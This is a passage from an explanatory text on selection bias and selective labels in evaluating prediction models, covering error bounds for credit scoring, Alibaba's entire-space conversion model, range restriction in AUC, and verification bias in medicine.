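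The random assignment of officers also narrows the range, this time without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose the lenient officer approves half of the applicants from B and 65% of those repay. Then between 32.5% and 82.5% of all the officer's applicants from B would repay. The strict officer sees the same mix of applicants, so the same limits apply to the strict officer's applicants from B, and the range narrows from 90 points to 50.

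Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to loans, and 2% of those loans were in default within five months. They trained a credit score on the funded loans and estimated its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If funding depended only on recorded features, the error would be 0.143 and the AUC 0.637. If unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones, the error would be between 0.138 and 0.182. If they were up to 1.5 times as likely, the AUC would be between 0.575 and 0.705.

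The squared error is oddly large, since predicting a 2% risk for every funded loan would give an error of about 0.02. Either the score's probabilities were far too high, or the test sample contained many more defaulters than the bank's loans did. The results are therefore more useful for showing how much the conclusions depend on Γ than for judging the score.

The score was less accurate for poorer applicants, with an error of 0.169 below the median income and 0.136 above it. The researchers calculated that Γ would have to be 1.69 for this difference to disappear. Someone who doubts the difference must therefore argue that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded details. When accuracy was measured by AUC, the two income groups were already indistinguishable at Γ = 1.25.

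### When some causes of selection are known

Hospitals often know some of the reasons why patients appear in their records, and public statistics describe the wider population. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) uses this information to put an upper bound on how badly a model could perform outside the hospital. It divides the causes of selection into those whose distribution in the target population is fully known, such as age, and those recorded only for the selected patients, for which the analyst has just an average and a variance for the target population.

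In the lender example, suppose the officers were impressed by steady jobs, and the lender records jobs only for the people it approves. Among applicants from B, 90% of those with steady jobs would repay, as would 50% of those without. Three-quarters of the borrowers from B have steady jobs, which gives the 80% repayment rate the lender sees. A quarter of all applicants from B have steady jobs, which gives the true rate of 60%.

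The lender does not know that last share, but whatever it is, the model cannot be wrong about more than 50% of B, because that is the error rate among people without steady jobs. If jobs make no difference in A, the overall error is at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The model is therefore at least 70% accurate, a much better guarantee than 44.5%.

The theorem generalises this. Let k be the known causes of selection, h the ones recorded only for selected cases, x the inputs the model uses and y the label. Then

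error in the target population ≤ average over labelled cases of w × m × loss

w = P(k) / P(k | s=1)

m = (largest value of P(x, y | k, h, s=1) over all h) / P(x, y | k, s=1)

The factor w is the ordinary importance weight for the known causes, and m allows for the least favourable value of the other causes. For a borrower in B who defaulted, w is 5 and m is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

The proof is short. In the target population, P(x, y | k) is an average of P(x, y | k, h) over the different values of h, and an average cannot be greater than its largest term. The largest term can be measured among the selected cases if the theorem's assumptions hold:

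- Once k and h are known, selection has no further connection with the inputs or the label.
- Any combination of values that occurs in the target population can also occur among the selected cases.
- The loss is never negative.

The first assumption is strong because it requires the analyst to know that jobs affected the officers' decisions, though not how common steady jobs are. If officers relied on an impression that nobody recorded even for borrowers, the true error could be above the bound. The bound can also be much too high, because m takes the largest value separately for each combination of inputs and label, and there may be no single population with all those extremes.

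To find out which variables belong in h, Liu and colleagues look for weights on the selected cases that reproduce the target population's known averages, and keep the variables that clearly affect those weights. They tested the method on data from All of Us, an American research programme with over 600,000 participants, simulating the selection so that they knew the true error. The bound was at least as high as the true error in 97% of the tests, allowing for a very small shortfall. Weighting by the known causes alone gave a figure at least as high as the true error in 82%.

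On average, though, the weighted estimate was closer to the truth. Its log-loss was 0.01 too low, while the bound, though safer, was 0.06 too high. The researchers also tested only tasks on which the model did noticeably worse in the target population, which favours a cautious method. When they tried data with normally distributed inputs, their bound was too low as often as the rival methods' estimates were.

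The researchers then tested a real case of selection. They trained models on MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of records from more than 200,000 patients at a single American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and treated All of Us as the target population. Both collections had the data needed for predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, so the researchers could compare the estimated increase in error with the true increase. The bound came close to the true increase for both conditions, and the weighting methods did considerably worse. For predicting death within eight hours, All of Us lacked the data to check the estimate. The bound indicated that the model would do worse outside the hospital, which agrees with earlier studies of such models.

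This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from two checkable tasks, which the researchers chose because the model's error rose by at least 0.03 in log-loss. All of Us participants are also volunteers, so they imperfectly represent the American population.

### Predicting only for the patients a model can serve

Chauhan and colleagues train a system to predict both the illness and whether a patient would have been in the study. The system uses the second prediction to check whether a new patient resembles those with known outcomes, then either predicts the illness or refers the patient to a clinician. This avoids estimating how a model would perform on everyone. One version, T-Net, uses a separate network for each prediction, while the other, MT-Net, uses one network for both.

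They compared these systems with methods that correct for selection and make predictions for everyone. On artificial data, three such methods, including kernel mean matching, were almost perfect on the selected patients and close to chance on the others. On two sets of real patient data with simulated selection, the gap was between 5% and 33%. T-Net's AUC was always within 0.005 of that of a standard model tested only on patients like those in its training data.

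That comparison favours T-Net, because its AUC covers only the patients it accepts. Refusing the difficult cases raises the score of almost any model. A hospital would also need to know what share of patients the system does not assess and how well clinicians do with those patients.

The approach also assumes that selection depends only on the features, so it does not solve the problem of the missing relapses. A new patient with the same history as the hospital's patients would look typical of the study, so the system would accept them and predict a 25% risk of relapse when the true risk is 40%.

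The approach does handle a lack of overlap well. If a lender has approved almost nobody from group B, declining to score members of B is more honest than giving five or fifty times the weight to a handful of borrowers. Declining may disadvantage people who are already badly served. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that referring unscored patients to a clinician is better than giving them unreliable predictions or withholding the model from everyone.

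### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A critic can say that a range from 0.445 to 0.945 is useless because it cannot distinguish an excellent model from one that does worse than tossing a coin. The Australian bank had no outcomes for two-thirds of its applications, so its worst-case range for accuracy would be about 67 percentage points wide. A manager deciding whether to use a model will probably prefer a single number, even a doubtful one.

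Those who favour bounds reply that the range is wide because the data leave the answer uncertain, and that a single number hides an assumption without removing that uncertainty. The lender's reweighted score of 0.85 is more precise than the range, but it is wrong by ten points. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle what the manager should do.

Decisions do not always require a precise estimate. Rambachan and colleagues show how to choose the action whose worst possible result is best. Suppose the lender gains £1 on a loan that is repaid, loses £2 on a default, and gains or loses nothing by refusing. Lending is profitable if the chance of default is below one in three. The estimated risk in B from the restricted data is 20%, so the lender would lend to everyone in the group. If rejected applicants might default up to twice as often as approved ones, the risk could be as high as 38%,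 and the cautious choice is to refuse. The true risk is 40%, so refusing is right here, but if it had been 20%, the lender would have given up profitable loans.

Comparing two models can also be easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. Suppose a new model and an old one give different predictions for 10% of applicants, and the lender knows the outcome for 90% of those. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the new model is right in 80% of the disagreements with known outcomes, it is between 4.4 and 6.4 points more accurate overall, whatever the missing outcomes are. Each model's accuracy could still be anywhere in a range 50 points wide. If most of the disagreements were about rejected applicants, the comparison could not show which model is more accurate.

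Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop a similar idea for regulators who want to know whether a fairer or more accurate alternative to an algorithm exists. They measure fairness by how similar the rates of favourable decisions are in two groups. They give a test, which needs no assumption about selection, of whether the existing algorithm could be among the best available. If it could not, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. They have not yet published applications to real data.

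The objection is therefore strongest when most cases are unlabelled and the goal is to measure a model's accuracy rather than to compare two models. If 3% of cases are unlabelled, the worst-case range is only three points wide and requires no assumptions about the missing labels. If half are unlabelled, any useful range depends on a limit such as Γ, which has to come from outside the data.

The lender can at least make that choice explicit. If it needs 80% accuracy, its model qualifies as long as rejected applicants default no more than about 1.5 times as often as approved ones in the same group. Its officers met the applicants in group B before turning down nine out of ten of them, so they are well placed to judge whether that is plausible.

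## Training on every case: the entire-space model

An online shop has more information than the lender, because it knows whether customers clicked on each item it showed them and whether they bought it. Researchers at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba used both facts to train a model on all the items shown.

The shop wants to predict how likely a customer is to buy an item after clicking on it. It uses the prediction to rank items and to decide how much to bid for a click on an advert. The conventional method trains a network only on clicked items, with purchases as positive cases and the other clicks as negative cases, so the selection indicator s is whether the customer clicked. But the shop needs the prediction before it knows whether the customer will click, so it uses the model on every item.

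*Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems with training a model of purchases only on items that customers clicked. The first is sample selection bias. Clicks are rare and partly a matter of chance, so the training data may lack some of the combinations of customer and item that the model must score. The second is a shortage of training data. In Alibaba's data, a model of purchases had only 4% as many training cases as a model of clicks.

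A simple remedy is to add unclicked items to the training data, labeled as not bought. Suppose the shop shows similar items to similar customers 1,000 times, and they click 40 times and buy twice. The purchase rate after a click is 2/40, or 5%. If the developers add 100 of the 960 unclicked showings as negative cases, the rate appears to be 2/140, or 1.4%. The added labels are wrong because nobody knows what those customers would have done after a click.

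### A question with an answer for every item

The 1,000 showings give three rates. The click-through rate (CTR) is 40/1,000, or 4%. The conversion rate (CVR), the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, is 5%. The rate of both together (CTCVR) is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The number of clicks cancels when the first two are multiplied:

40/1,000 × 2/40 = 2/1,000

CTR × CVR = CTCVR

Let x be the recorded features of the customer and the item, y = 1 if the customer clicked, and z = 1 if the customer bought the item. For any x,

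P(y=1 | x) × P(z=1 | y=1, x) = P(y=1, z=1 | x)

(Ma and colleagues' text at one point defines CTR with z where it should have y, but their equation is correct.)

An unclicked item has no label for CVR, but its label for CTCVR is 0, because CTCVR counts only clicks followed by a purchase. CTR and CTCVR therefore have a true label for every item shown, and a model can learn both from the same population on which the shop will use it. CVR then follows from the identity.

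The strongest argument for entire-space training is that developers do not have to guess any labels, as they do when they treat unclicked items as rejected purchases. They also avoid giving large weights to a few clicked items that were unlikely to be clicked. Ma and colleagues say their model can "eliminate the two problems simultaneously".

### Two networks and one product

The Entire Space Multi-Task Model (ESMM) has two networks, one that predicts CTR and one that predicts CVR, and multiplies their outputs to get CTCVR.

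Both networks use the same embedding table, which turns each code in the data, such as a customer's or an item's identity number, into a list of 18 numbers that training adjusts. The table holds most of the model's parameters, and setting them well takes many examples. Sharing it lets the CVR network benefit from what the CTR network learns from unclicked items.

Write p for the predicted CTR of a showing and v for its predicted CVR. The loss is a sum over all N showings:

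L = Σ ℓ(y, p) + Σ ℓ(y × z, p × v)

ℓ(a, b) = −a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b)

Here ℓ is the log-loss. The first sum compares the predicted CTR with the clicks. The second compares the product with the label for "clicked and bought", which is 1 only if y and z are both 1. Neither sum compares v directly with a label, so the CVR network learns only through the product.

The 1,000 showings illustrate why this works. Suppose the model already predicts the right CTR, 0.04, for p. Each purchase pushes v up with a strength of 1/v, the size of the loss's slope. Each of the 998 showings without a purchase pushes v down with a strength of p / (1 − pv), whether or not the customer clicked. If v is 0.05, the two purchases push up with a total strength of 2 × 20 = 40, and the other showings push down with 998 × 0.0401, also about 40. Training therefore settles at 5%, the right CVR for the customers who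 clicked. *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2019) and later critics have disputed that this removes the bias.

An unclicked item affects v in proportion to p, its predicted chance of a click, so items that the customer would almost certainly have ignored have little effect. The simple remedy instead gives each added item as much weight as a real click without a purchase.

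### Why the model multiplies instead of dividing

A developer could also train separate networks for CTR and CTCVR, then estimate CVR by dividing the predicted CTCVR by the predicted CTR. But dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Suppose the true CTR is 0.2% and the true CTCVR is 0.01%, so the CVR is 5%. If the predicted CTCVR is correct but the predicted CTR is 0.1%, an error of only 0.1 percentage points, the estimated CVR doubles to 10%.

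The quotient can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. If one network predicts a CTR of 0.001 and the other a CTCVR of 0.0012, the estimated CVR is 1.2. Purchases after a click can't outnumber clicks, but training the networks separately doesn't enforce this limit.

In ESMM, the predicted CTR (p) and the predicted CVR (v) both lie between 0 and 1, so their product can never be larger than p. The CVR network outputs v directly, so no division is needed. However, multiplying p and v doesn't make up for missing data. An item with a CTR of 0.1% that is shown 1,000 times gets about one click, so its predicted CVR must come mainly from what the network has learned about similar items.

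### Results on Alibaba's data

Ma and colleagues took their data from recommendations on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The full dataset has 8.95 billion showings, 324 million clicks and 1.8 million purchases. They also published a sample of about 1%, called Ali-CCP, with 84 million showings, 3.4 million clicks and 18,000 purchases.

They compared ESMM with six other methods, all using networks of the same size. They trained each model on the earlier half of the data, tested it on the later half, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average AUC on the public sample, multiplied by 100, so random guessing would score 50.

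| Method | How it estimates CVR | Clicked items: purchase | All items: click and purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Trains on clicked items | 66.00 | 62.07 |
| AMAN | Adds unclicked items as negatives | 65.21 | 63.53 |
| Oversampling | Copies the purchases several times | 67.18 | 63.05 |
| Unbias | Corrects for the chance of a click by rejection sampling | 66.65 | 63.56 |
| Division | Divides CTCVR by CTR | 67.56 | 63.62 |
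| ESMM-NS | ESMM without a shared embedding table | 68.25 | 64.44 |
| ESMM | Full model | 68.56 | 65.32 |

Each method's click-and-purchase score is its predicted CVR multiplied by the same CTR predictions, which came from a separate network, so differences in how well the methods predict click-and-purchase come only from the CVR estimates. ESMM beat the base model by 2.56 points on clicked items and 3.25 points on all items. On the full dataset, the gains were 2.18 and 2.32 points. The base model handled most of the site's traffic at the time, and the ESMM paper describes even a 0.1-point gain as remarkable for a system of that size.

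The base model's two scores, 66.00 and 62.07, measure different things, so the four-point gap does not show how much the restricted test overestimated the model's performance. The first score measures how well predicted CVR ranks clicked items that were bought above clicked items that were not. The second measures how well predicted CTCVR ranks purchased items above all other items, clicked or not. Both tests use the same purchases, but about 96% of the negative cases in the second are items that nobody clicked.

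The second score can also be higher. In *Entire Space Multi-Task Modeling via Post-Click Behavior Decomposition for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wen, Lv and colleagues, 2019), which uses other Alibaba data, a conventional network scored 80.65 on clicked items and 81.61 on all items. In *ESMC* (Jiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from the food-delivery service Eleme, ESMM itself scored 71.9 and 82.4 in the largest of six cities. Comparing the columns therefore doesn't measure how much a restricted test inflates a score.

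The results on Ali-CCP have held up. In *Serving-Aligned Entire-Space Conversion Modeling via Click-Through Rate Knowledge Distillation*, Dolin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained ESMM ten times on these data and got average scores of 69.5 on clicked items and 66.0 on all items. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.0131 on clicked items and 0.00046 on all items. This measure falls as purchases become rarer, and they are about 25 times rarer among all items than among clicked ones.

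### How much comes from sharing the embeddings

ESMM trains on every item and lets the CVR network use embeddings learned from clicks. Ma and colleagues' version without sharing, ESMM-NS, helps to separate the effects of these two changes. It achieved 2.25 of ESMM's 2.56-point gain on clicked items and 2.37 of its 3.25-point gain on all items. Sharing embeddings added the remaining 0.31 and 0.88 points. The 0.31 is smaller than the usual variation between repeats, so sharing may have made no real difference on clicked items.

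That suggests entire-space training accounts for most of the improvement, but a later study found that sharing alone works just as well. In *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction*, O'Brien, Liu and colleagues (2021) used data on adverts for mobile apps on Twitter and its advertising network, with more than five billion showings, over 50 million clicks and several million installations. They trained each model on 14 days of data and tested it on the fifteenth, measuring log-loss on the predicted probability that a user would click and install the app. The baseline used separate networks for clicks and installations, the second trained only on clicked adverts.

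| Model | Installation data | Shares layers with the click network | Multiplies CTR by CVR in training | Score relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers only | Clicked adverts | Yes | No | +1.3% |
| ESMM | All adverts | Yes | Yes | +1.2% |
| ESMM without sharing | All adverts | No | Yes | +0.9% |
| Two separate outputs | All adverts | Yes | No | +0.3% |
| One network for click and installation | All adverts | No click network | No | −2.0% |

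The best model in the table trained its installation predictions only on clicked adverts. ESMM's better score is therefore weak evidence that selection bias caused the conventional model's errors. The improvement could equally come from having more data for the layers that the two tasks share. The gains from sharing layers and from entire-space training were also not cumulative, since ESMM has both and did no better than the model with shared layers only. O'Brien and colleagues thought that more tuning might improve ESMM, which was the model most sensitive to its settings.

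Training on every case is not enough on its own. In the last row, a single network trained on all adverts to predict "clicked and installed" directly did worse than the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that installations are so rare that such a network learns noise without help from the click labels. The multiplication in ESMM provides that help by reducing the effect of adverts that the user was unlikely to click.

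In *Modeling the Sequential Dependence among Audience Multi-step Conversions with Multi-task Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar difference on Ali-CCP. A single-task network scored 58.1 at predicting purchases among all items shown, and ESMM scored 62.9.

If scarcity explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink as the data include more purchases. Results from Alibaba fit this. ESMM's lead over a conventional network on clicked items was 2.6 points with 18,000 purchases, 3.3 points with 227,000 and 2.2 points with 1.8 million. *Hierarchically Modeling Micro and Macro Behaviors via Multi-Task Learning* (Wen, Bao and colleagues, 2021) used much larger training sets and reported a lead of 0.18 points with 5 million purchases, 0.02 with 16 million and 0.17 with 32 million. These studies used different features and networks, so the amount of data may not be the only reason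 for the difference.

A small gain in AUC can still matter to a shop. In a two-week live test in the 2021 study, the conversion rate was 2.76% higher in relative terms with ESMM than with the conventional model, equivalent to a rise from 1% to about 1.03%. In the earlier live test by Wen, Lv and colleagues, ESMM did only slightly better than a conventional network.

### Longer chains of actions

Between clicking and buying, customers often put an item in the shopping cart or on a wish list, and these actions are more common than purchases. Wen, Lv and colleagues found that about 1% of clicks on their platform led to a purchase, while 10% led the customer to put the item in the cart. Their model, ESM², adds a step for these actions to the chain between click and purchase.

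The CVR then has two parts, one for customers who take this step and one for those who buy without it. Suppose that 10% of customers who click put the item in the cart, that 8% of those buy it, and that 0.2% of the others buy it anyway:

CVR = 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.002 = 0.0098

ESM² predicts these three probabilities and the CTR with four networks that share an embedding table. Its loss has one part for clicks, one for clicks followed by the extra step, and one for clicks followed by a purchase, each calculated over every item shown. The data contained 2.5 million extra steps and only 227,000 purchases, so the extra steps gave the model many more positive examples to learn from. ESM² scored 84.86 on clicked items, against 83.98 for ESMM, and raised the conversion rate by 3% over ESMM in a live test.

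The 2021 model, HM³, adds smaller actions, such as reading an item's comments or chatting with the seller. In the same live test, ESMM raised the conversion rate by 2.76%, ESM² by 4.84% and HM³ by 8.27%.

Companies have applied the idea to other kinds of purchase. Xi and colleagues modelled how people get a credit card from the Chinese company Meituan. A person sees a banner, clicks on it, applies, is approved and then activates the card. Xi and colleagues argue that multiplying probabilities passes too little information from one step to the next, and that one bad prediction spoils all the others. Their model instead passes a list of numbers between the steps and adds a penalty if it predicts that a later step is more likely than an earlier one. On Ali-CCP, it scored 65.3 for purchases, compared with 62.9 for ESMM. In *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning*, Tan, Tang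 and colleagues (2023) treat a guest's earlier actions on the accommodation site as milestones on the way to a booking. Airbnb uses their model in four products.

### Where the chain breaks

The identity holds only if every purchase follows a recorded click. The model cannot represent a customer who sees an advert and later buys by going straight to the shop, because then y = 0 and z = 1. For this reason, Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, left ESMM out of their tests on data from a marketing company. They tested it on data from the advertising company Criteo, where they checked that every purchase had a click. Compared with always predicting the average rate, ESMM reduced the log-loss by 30.2% and a conventional network by 28.9%. The difference is smaller than the variation between test days.

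Late purchases cause another problem. In the Criteo data, a purchase could come up to 12 days after the advert appeared. A showing can be labelled as a purchase as soon as one happens, but it can be labelled as a non-purchase only after enough time has passed. ESMM's training data therefore included recent purchases but left out recent showings that had not yet led to one. This is selection on the outcome, and training on both clicked and unclicked items does not correct it. ESMM's average prediction was off by about 3.3 percentage points, against a true purchase rate of 4.9%. Tejera Vicente and colleagues' own model, which predicts purchases separately for different periods after the advert, was off by about 0.3 points. Ma and colleagues had set this problem aside because delays on Taobao were tolerable, and suggested combining ESMM with existing methods for handling them.

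The steps in a longer chain can also happen in different visits. Jiang and colleagues describe a customer who clicks on a meal and puts it in the cart, closes the app, and buys it on a later visit. Multiplying the probabilities for a single visit gives the wrong answer here because the purchase happens in another visit. The researchers matched earlier cart actions to later purchases and stopped multiplying the cart and purchase probabilities. Their model predicts the two outcomes with separate networks, and a penalty keeps the networks similar.

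In all six cities, ESM² scored about four to five points higher than ESMM on clicked items, so the information about the cart was very useful. Jiang and colleagues' model, ESMC, scored less than 0.25 points higher than ESM² in five cities and 0.9 points higher in the other. In a week of live testing, a simpler version of ESMC produced 1.05% more orders than Eleme's existing system, which was not an entire-space model.

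The click predictions can also change between training and use. According to Dolin and colleagues at Reddit, many current conversion models build on ESMM, but companies may keep only the CVR network and multiply its output by predictions from a separate click model. Suppose ESMM predicts a CTR of 4% and a CVR of 5% for an item, but the separate click model predicts a CTR of 6%. The predicted CTCVR is then 0.3% instead of the 0.2% that ESMM learned.

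They dealt with this by training ESMM's CTR network partly to imitate the click model already in use. In their best version, the CTR part of the loss gave a weight of 0.7 to the click model's predictions and 0.3 to the actual clicks. The AUC for click-and-purchase on all items rose from 66.0 to 67.4. The AUC for purchases among clicked items rose from 69.5 to 70.6, although they had not changed the part of the loss that trains the CVR network.

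## Whether a restricted test always flatters the model

Most of the restricted tests described so far made the model look better than it is, but a restricted test can also make a model look worse. The program that always named a faulty line was right on 80% of faulty files but only 8% of all files. The program that could report no fault was right on 80% of faulty files and 93.5% of all files. Whether a restricted test overstates or understates performance depends on which cases the filter removed and on the measure, because removing the same cases can raise one measure and lower another.

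### One loan book, two conclusions

Suppose a lender's model sorts 1,000 applicants into two bands of 500. In the low-risk band, 400 would repay and 100 would default. In the high-risk band, 100 would repay and 400 would default. If the lender approves everyone, it can pair each of the 500 defaulters with each of the 500 people who repay, which makes 250,000 pairs. In 160,000 pairs the defaulter is in the high-risk band and the other person in the low-risk band, so the model ranks them correctly. In 10,000 it ranks them the wrong way round. In the remaining 80,000 both people are in the same band, and a tie counts as half:

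AUC = (160,000 + 40,000) / 250,000 = 0.80

Now suppose the lender approves only the low-risk band. All its borrowers have the same score, so every pair is a tie.

| Measure | All applicants | Low-risk band only |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 50% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (defaulters the model flags) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity (others it does not flag) | 80% | 100% |

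A manager who looks at losses on the approved loans will think lending is safer than it would be across all applicants. An analyst who looks at the AUC on those loans may discard the model as no better than guessing, even though the model did all the screening that kept losses down. Accuracy on the approved loans happens to match accuracy across all applicants.

People who differ a lot are easier to rank, so a filter that leaves only similar people tends to lower a model's AUC. Statisticians call this range restriction. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, measured the effect of age spread on QRISK2, a British model that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. Its AUC averaged 0.83 across 364 general practices. A practice's AUC was about 0.05 higher for each five-year increase in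 the standard deviation of its patients' ages.

The same effect makes it hard to interpret a change in AUC when a model is used in a new place. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* tested one model of recovery after bleeding around the brain on many groups of patients. The AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, partly because the mix of patients differed. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examined a statistical test that relied only on the change in AUC. The test signalled a problem when only the mix of patients had changed, and missed a real problem when the model's predictors had become weaker but a more varied mix of patients hid this.

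### Easy cases, hard cases and one-sided labels

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen tested the same model with five different filters for choosing the test cases. They generated 10,000 cases, each with two features and a yes-or-no outcome, and gave the model the exact formula that produced the outcomes. Its probabilities were therefore correct, but it still misclassified about a quarter of the cases because the outcomes were partly due to chance.

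One filter kept a random half of the cases. Another favoured hard cases, those with a predicted probability near 50%, and a third favoured easy ones. Two other filters depended only on the label. One kept every negative case and half of the positive ones, and the other did the reverse.

| Measure | All cases | Random half | Hard cases | Easy cases | Extra negatives | Extra positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
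| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Area under precision–recall curve | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Filtering for hard cases lowered all six measures, and filtering for easy cases raised them all. The model is right nine times in ten when it gives a case a 90% probability, but only slightly more than half the time when it gives 55%. Neither filter changed the calibration, because among cases with the same features, the labelled ones were a random sample.

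Selection on the label had the opposite pattern. Sensitivity is an average over positive cases and specificity is an average over negative ones, so dropping half of the positives at random changes neither. Accuracy stayed at 0.75 only because sensitivity and specificity were equal, and precision changed with prevalence. Selection on the label also distorted calibration. When half of the positives had no labels, a model whose probabilities were right appeared to overstate the risk, whereas the missing relapses at the hospital had made a model that understated the risk look right.

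Weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection recovered the true value of every measure. For the last two filters, this worked because the researchers had set the selection probabilities themselves and so knew how those probabilities depended on the label, which an analyst with real data would not know.

### A model that removes its own easy cases

A model in use can change which cases have labels. Corbin and colleagues studied this with records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics. Doctors order many blood tests whose results are easy to predict, and a model that identifies them could spare patients some blood draws. The researchers chose three tests: haematocrit, sodium, and troponin I, which indicates heart damage. For each, they trained a network on 40,000 orders from 2015 to 2018 to predict whether the result would be abnormal, and tested it on 10,000 orders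 from 2020.

They then simulated what would happen if the hospital used the models. Whenever the predicted probability of an abnormal result was very high or very low, for example above 90% or below 10%, an alert would advise the doctor to cancel the order. They assumed that doctors always complied. A cancelled test has no result, so only the orders the model was unsure about still had labels. The AUC on those orders was up to 20% too low. A team monitoring that figure might conclude that the model had deteriorated and withdraw it, even though the AUC was low because doctors had cancelled tests as the alerts advised.

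Their remedy is to withhold a small share of the alerts at random. Suppose 600 of 1,000 orders qualify for an alert and the system withholds 5% of the alerts. Thirty of the 600 tests then go ahead, and their results represent all 600. Each of the 30 gets a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20, and each of the 400 orders that did not qualify gets a weight of 1. The AUC calculation then weights each pair of a positive and a negative case by the product of their two weights. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUC at every setting the researchers tried.

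The hospital chooses the selection probability and a random number generator applies it, so the method does not need to assume that selection depends only on recorded features. In practice, doctors would sometimes order a test despite the alert, perhaps because of something they noticed about the patient. Corbin and colleagues would treat those results as missing, since nobody knows the probability of an override.

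Withholding alerts has two drawbacks. Thirty patients have a blood test that the model classified as unnecessary, and the estimate is imprecise. The 430 labelled orders are only as informative about an average as roughly 81 random ones, according to the formula for effective sample size. Withholding fewer alerts would spare more patients the test but make the weights larger and the estimate noisier.

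Unweighted results did not always get worse as the system issued more alerts. With a random 5% of alerts withheld, the measured AUC first fell as the researchers lowered the certainty needed for an alert, then rose towards the true value. When almost every order qualifies for an alert, almost every remaining result comes from the random 5%.

Companies already use random checks of this kind. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that screens content for quality, sends doubtful items to reviewers and passes the rest automatically. Reviewers also audit some passed items, each chosen with a known probability, and the developers weight those audits to estimate how many bad items the system misses. Suppose reviewers find 850 bad items among those sent to them, then audit one in 50 of the passed items and find three more. Those three represent about 150 bad items that were passed, so the system misses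 about 15% of all bad items. Without weights, the miss rate would appear to be 3 out of 853, or 0.4%. The restricted measure is far too favourable here, whereas it was too harsh in the hospital example.

Evaluation is harder when an alert changes the outcome, for example because doctors treat the patient and prevent the illness. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that weighting can correct for this only if there is some randomness in who gets the intervention. The paper also shows that, in a randomised trial, calculating the AUC separately for treated and untreated patients and then combining the two can lead an analyst to choose the wrong model.

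### When something else chooses the cases

Tax authorities and insurers often investigate only the cases that a model rates as suspicious. Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, examined how this affects the ROC curve, which plots a model's sensitivity against its specificity at every possible threshold. He proved that testing a model only on its highest-scoring cases lowers its measured sensitivity at every level of specificity, so the area under the curve (AUC) is too low. The proof assumes that the scores and the underlying tendency to be positive jointly follow a normal distribution.

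He illustrated this with ratings of white wine. A model trained to predict which wines experts would consider good had an AUC of 0.83 on 1,665 test wines. If the experts had tasted only the half that the model rated highest, the AUC would have been 0.60.

The result is less predictable when a different selector chooses the test cases. Cook simulated a model with a true AUC of 0.830 and kept the half of the cases that the selector ranked highest:

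| How the selector ranked cases | Measured AUC |
|---|---|
| By good evidence unrelated to the model's score | 0.936 |
| By the model's score plus random noise | 0.796 |
| By the model's score plus other good evidence | 0.683 |

Tax audits illustrate why the first figure is so high. Suppose auditors choose returns by tip-offs, the model reads only the accounts, and a return is wrong if the tip-off and the accounts together look bad enough. A correct return with a strong tip-off must then have very clean accounts, so the model gives it a very low score and easily ranks it below the wrong ones. In the last row, a return with clean accounts is selected only if the tip-off is strong, and one with a weak tip-off only if the accounts look bad. The two kinds of evidence then tend to offset each other among the selected returns, so the model's score is less useful for identifying the wrong ones.

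Cook also proposed a correction. Like Heckman's, it fits one equation for selection and another for the outcome. It then draws the ROC curve that the fitted equations imply. For the wines it gave an AUC of 0.81, close to the true 0.83. In the three simulations it gave 0.854, 0.832 and 0.779, in the order of the table. When the selector's scores were available, the average corrected AUC was within 0.001 of the true value. These simulations favour the method, because Cook generated the data from the normal distribution that it assumes.

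### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors call a version of this problem verification bias. Patients who screen positive usually go on to a definitive test, such as a biopsy, while most patients who screen negative do not. Researchers who use only the patients who had the definitive test will overestimate the screening test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have biopsies, which find cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have biopsies, which find cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%.

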